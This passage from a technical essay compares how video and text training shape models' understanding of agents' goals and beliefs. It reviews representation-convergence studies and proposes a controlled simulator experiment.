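The robot planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, also loses part of this ability. The cooking probe used V-JEPA 2's encoder and original predictor, and it received several seconds of video at once. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder processes each frame separately, so any information about how a person is moving has to come from its predictor. That predictor replaced the original one and was trained only on clips of a robot arm handling objects.

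Sokoban doesn't test whether an agent can predict how somebody else will respond, because a box stays where the player leaves it. DreamZero comes closer to dealing with people, because one of its new tasks was shaking hands, on which it averaged 59.2% progress. But the instruction told it to shake hands, and it could do so by reproducing what a handshake looks like.

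## Separating modality from content, objective, scale and action

Every comparison so far changes more than the modality. V-JEPA 2 and a language model also differ in who produced their training data, their training objective, the amount of data they learned from and what their developers did with them afterwards. Any of these differences could produce a gap in scores on tests about agents, even if models could learn as much about agents from video as from text.

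### Six rival explanations

The first possible explanation for the gap is *human-written content*, in which a writer has already picked out what matters. If this is correct, a model should learn much less from text that no human wrote.

*Explicit mental-state words* such as "wants", "thinks" and "forgot" work rather like labels, which a silent clip lacks. This is a separate explanation from human authorship, because people write texts without such words, such as bus timetables, and a simple program could print many sentences about what imaginary people believe.

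V-JEPA's large lead over a pixel-predicting model on IntPhys suggests that the *training objective* can matter a great deal within one modality. A gap between a pixel-predicting video model and a language model may therefore come from the objective rather than the modality.

The *amount of data and compute* is hard to compare between video and text, partly because the result depends on how data is measured. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* repeats an estimate by LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. But a video collection with far more bytes than a library of novels could still contain far fewer examples of somebody acting on a mistaken belief.

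*Access to actions* could matter too, since the robot systems needed some recordings of actions as well as video. Text often supplies part of what video leaves out. For example, "She pushed the door, but it stuck" describes both the action and its failure.

*Human feedback* comes after pretraining. Raters may prefer answers that respond to what the user meant, so some of a language model's skill with people could come from this feedback. Feedback can change a model's behaviour in ways that the training text doesn't explain. The same paper reviews research on words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", and the evidence suggests that learning from human feedback is the source. Most video encoders get no comparable feedback, though V-JEPA 2 roughly doubled its score on social similarity after training on a few thousand human judgements.

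### A diary on film and a log of coordinates

Suppose a woman reads her diary aloud on camera: "I was sure I'd left my cup on the left." The recording is a video, but it contains human-written content and mental-state words. An encoder that takes no audio, such as V-JEPA 2, would receive only images of her face and moving lips. A model that also predicts the soundtrack would have to predict her next word, so it would be partly a language model.

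The opposite case is a text file with a million lines like "t=14, hand 0.42 0.81, cup 0.60 0.75". A language model could train on it in the usual way, but the file has no author and nothing in it states what anyone wants. The model would have to infer the goal from the path of the hand, much as a viewer does. ToMnet, which learned about false beliefs from moves in a grid, was close to this case.

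If the format of the data is what counts, a model should learn more about agents from the log of coordinates than from the diary film. That would be very surprising, at least for beliefs. A defender of the strong reading could reasonably reply that the modality that matters is language, whether written or spoken. But this changes the claim from one about how the data are encoded to one about their content, and the log then no longer counts as an example of learning from text.

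*ICLWorld* (2026) kept the content nearly fixed by giving agents the same rule either in writing or as a video demonstration. On computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well with both, while four weaker models did better with text, by an average of 6.1 points. Text gave no advantage when the rule was visible in the finished result, such as how to arrange some items, but it helped by 4.5 to 9.6 points when the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select. Goals are hidden in much the same way. But these agents had already learned from huge amounts of text, so the experiment measures how well they follow a lesson, not what they would have learned if they had been trained on video from the start.

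### Words that change perception

Words might change perception as well as add information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reviews evidence that learning a language has this effect in people. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguish two blues faster when one is called light blue and the other dark blue. The advantage disappears if they have to do a verbal task at the same time. Learning to read changes responses even in the first area of the cortex to process vision. Some related findings have not held up, including reports that colour words have a stronger effect on the right side of the visual field.

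Similarly, training with the word "forgot" might lead a model to track who left the room before the cups changed places, and the model might still do so in silent footage. Mental-state words would then improve what a model learns from video, even if the test clips contained no words.

The paper also points out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still reason about other people's minds. This suggests that such reasoning isn't done in words. But these people had learned a language before their injury, so their case doesn't show whether the reasoning could have developed without one.

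In the paper's experiments, a robot model called OpenVLA-OFT was tested with instructions that conflicted with the scene. When instructions had been the only guide to the task during training, the robot followed the conflicting instructions 97% of the time. When the arrangement of objects had also revealed the task during training, it followed them at most 1% of the time. The modalities were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from language depended on what information the language added to the images. A second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, still followed the instructions 28% of the time in the latter case, so the training recipe matters too. A model might likewise ignore statements about beliefs if the actions on screen already made those beliefs obvious.

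### The platonic representation hypothesis

Differences between modalities might also fade as models grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and sentences both depict the same events. If so, a large enough video model and a large enough language model would represent the woman and her cups in much the same way, although one might need far more data than the other.

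Their main argument concerns an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Such a network ends up with similarities of the form

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

plus a constant. If a teapot and a cup each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 2%, their similarity is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. The probabilities belong to the events, so they are the same whether the network receives pictures or words. Colours provide a real example. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout of colours from which pixels occur together in images and from which words occur together in text.

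To measure convergence, researchers give one model a set of pictures or clips and another model the captions. They can't compare the activations directly, because the numbers in one network have no counterparts in the other. Instead they check whether the two models agree about which items are alike. For each item $i$, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the average overlap:

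$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{video}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the video model places the clip of the woman reaching nearest to clips of someone pouring tea, someone opening a jar and someone picking up a pen. If the language model's three nearest captions describe the tea clip, the pen clip and a clip of a man drinking coffee, the overlap is two thirds.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that half the field thinks this convergence hypothesis is obvious and the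 other half thinks it is obviously wrong.

### Alignment between video and text

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, extended the measurement to video. They tested 121 vision and language models, mainly on sets of 1,024 clips. In one set, each clip lasted about ten seconds and had ten captions by different people. The model that agreed best with text was a version of VideoMAE V2, which had learned from video without any text. (This is the model family that did barely better than random networks on IntPhys, so agreement with captions and surprise at impossible events are clearly different abilities.)

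The score depended heavily on how much each model received at test time. Using ten captions instead of one raised it by 60% on average. For VideoMAE V2, the results closely fitted

$$\text{score} = 0.41 - 0.15\,n_f^{-0.75} - 0.13\,n_c^{-1.3},$$

with $n_f$ frames and $n_c$ captions. This gives 0.26 for 16 frames and one caption, and 0.40 for 80 frames and ten captions. So part of the earlier disagreement came from thin descriptions, but the formula levels off at 0.41, and further captions would hardly help. Video generators agreed with text only weakly.

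In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) think that such scores reflect only coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between VideoMAE V2 and a language model also fell as the collection grew, though the researchers tested only up to 100,000 videos.

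The dispute is partly about what should count as convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for chance, which removed most of the evidence for global agreement but left agreement about close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) did find agreement about relations across the whole collection, but much less agreement about exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) placed nearest neighbours near the bottom of a hierarchy of criteria.

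### Similar geometry without goals or beliefs

Even perfect agreement between two models would not show whether both represent an agent's goals. Suppose a video model represents each clip with many numbers for the scene and one for the woman's goal, which is 0.1 if she wants the blue cup and −0.1 if she wants the red one. If the model measures similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, a shared goal adds 0.01 and a different goal subtracts 0.01. A second model has the same numbers for the scene but none for the goal. Both models will choose the same neighbours unless two candidates' similarity scores are within 0.02 of each other, so they could easily score 1 for agreement. Yet a probe could recover her goal only from the first model.

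The measure also barely captures the order of events, which false beliefs depend on. Zhu and colleagues used captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". For language models, the nearest caption was usually the one with the colours reversed, which has the same words but the opposite meaning. With real videos, describing the events in the wrong order lowered the agreement only slightly. Language models can tell "before" from "after" when they answer questions, so the measure is mainly at fault. Still, a scene where a woman leaves before the swap and one where she leaves after it could count as near neighbours in both models.

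Huh and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. The woman's belief falls within that limit if a film shows enough of what she saw and did, but it may fall outside if the film shows only her hand on the door. In that case, scaling up the models would not make them agree about her belief.

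### Training one model on text and video

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, come closer to isolating the effect of the data by training multimodal models from scratch instead of starting from a finished language model. The default network has 2.3 billion weights. It learns text by predicting the next token, learns images by diffusion, and treats each video as a series of images.

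One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text alone. Others learned from a similar amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other material: video without text, images with captions, or a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings with actions. Adding video made the model slightly better at predicting web text but slightly worse at predicting a less familiar collection of notes. Captioned images worsened text prediction the most, probably because captions are unlike ordinary writing. So here the kind of text in the mixture mattered more than whether the mixture included images or video.

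The navigation experiment used recordings from robots. The model received four camera frames and a movement written out as numbers, and predicted the next view. A separate program then planned a route to a photographed destination from these predictions, using the same kind of search as V-JEPA 2-AC.

Tong and colleagues began with 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings. Adding 50 billion more tokens of the same recordings moderately improved the planned routes. Adding ordinary video instead improved them most, and captioned images and plain text also helped. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, results were nearly as good when navigation recordings made up 1% of the data as when they made up much more.

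With the number of added tokens held equal, the model learned more about moving through space from video than from text. It is less clear why text helped at all. It may have helped because the movements were written as numbers, which a model that has read a lot of text is better at interpreting.

The experiment did not test whether the models learned about anyone's goals or beliefs. The photograph supplied the destination, and the search program did the planning. The models also had no later training from human feedback. Even the "pure video" was not free of language, because the default image encoder, SigLIP 2, had learned from captions. The encoder also processed only one frame per second, each separately, which leaves out most of the movement in a three-second reach.

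Their results on scale make any fair comparison harder. The best amount of training data grew with computation $C$ as $C^{0.63}$ for images and $C^{0.53}$ for text. Making a model 100 times larger raises the ideal ratio of visual data to text 14-fold. Training two large models on equal numbers of tokens would therefore put the visual one at a disadvantage.

### The missing experiment

An experiment in a simulator could separate most of the six explanations. A simulated woman would have a known goal and a known belief about where her cup is, and would plan her movements based on both. The experimenters would record each episode in four ways and train a separate network from scratch on each type of recording.

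| | Without stated mental states | With stated mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Video | A silent animation | The same animation, with thought bubbles that picture the cup she wants and where she believes it is |
| Text | A log of positions and movements | The same log, with lines such as "she thinks the blue cup is on the left" |

In the video, thoughts would appear in bubbles rather than subtitles, because subtitles would add text. All four networks would have the same design, size and objective, and both video and text would be converted into sequences of tokens.

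The test episodes would contain no bubbles and no statements. In one, the woman returns to the two cupboards after either watching the cups change places or missing the swap. The experimenters would compare the probabilities that each network assigns to the two doors, so no network would have to answer in words. They could test understanding of goals with the swapped cups, and planning with the two colleagues who block the way round a table.

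*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests already trained models on the same puzzle states, shown either as screenshots or as text generated from the recorded board, and keeps the instructions and the budget fixed. The new experiment would apply that control to training.

| If this explains the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Modality | The plain log beats the silent animation at every size, even with equal information |
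| Human-written content | The plain log and the silent animation do equally well, and text pulls ahead only when people write the accounts |
| Mental-state words | Stated mental states help in both formats, most of all with beliefs |
| Training objective | The gap shrinks or reverses when both networks predict abstract descriptions instead of raw tokens |
| Data and compute | The gap is large at first and closes as the video network grows and trains on more episodes |
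| Access to actions | Adding the woman's motor commands to both versions removes the gap |
| Human feedback | The gap appears only after later training that the text network gets and the video network doesn't |

Several of these could be true together. For instance, if statements about beliefs helped the text network but not the video network, the reason might be that the thought bubbles are harder to interpret. The experimenters could check this by training a network to report what each bubble shows.

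Giving the video and text networks equal compute also means giving them unequal experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 100 steps and its text log needs 30 tokens per step. At 256 tokens per frame, the number Tong and colleagues used for an image, the video needs 25,600 tokens and the log needs 3,000. With the same number of tokens, the text network would train on more than eight times as many episodes. The experimenters would have to run two comparisons, one with equal episodes and one with equal compute.

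### Matching the information

The hardest part is making the log and the animation contain the same information. If an object has the name "cup 1" throughout the log, that name identifies the cup behind the closed door as the one that went in. A video network has to learn to make this connection. If the log lists the cup's position while the door is shut, it includes information that no viewer could see. But a log without names or hidden positions is no longer much like the text people write.

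Koepke and colleagues describe a trivial way to match text and images exactly, by writing out every pixel value as text or rendering captions as images. Both conversions keep the information but lose what makes each format useful. They could still serve as extra controls here. If a network learned as much from images of the log's text as from the log itself, the pixel format itself would not be the obstacle to learning.

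*StudentSim* (2026) compared two small finished models on chess, giving one a written description of the position and the other the same description plus a picture of the board. They scored 0.536 and 0.537, respectively, because the description already gave the whole position.

The same information may be harder for a model to use in one format than in another. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), an agent trained on text scored 87.5% when given text and 43.0% when given screenshots. With what the paper calls an aligned reader for the screen, it scored 81.5%, so most of its difficulty had been in reading the screen rather than choosing what to do. A video network could fail the cupboard test for the same reason.

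One could check whether the log and the animation contain the same information by training one decoder to recover the log from the animation and another to redraw the animation from the log. Koepke and colleagues propose a similar round trip for real images, to test whether language can capture everything in a picture. The round trip could be nearly perfect in a simulator but probably not with real footage, because no description of reasonable length would record details such as the exact timing of a woman's hesitation before she reached for a door.
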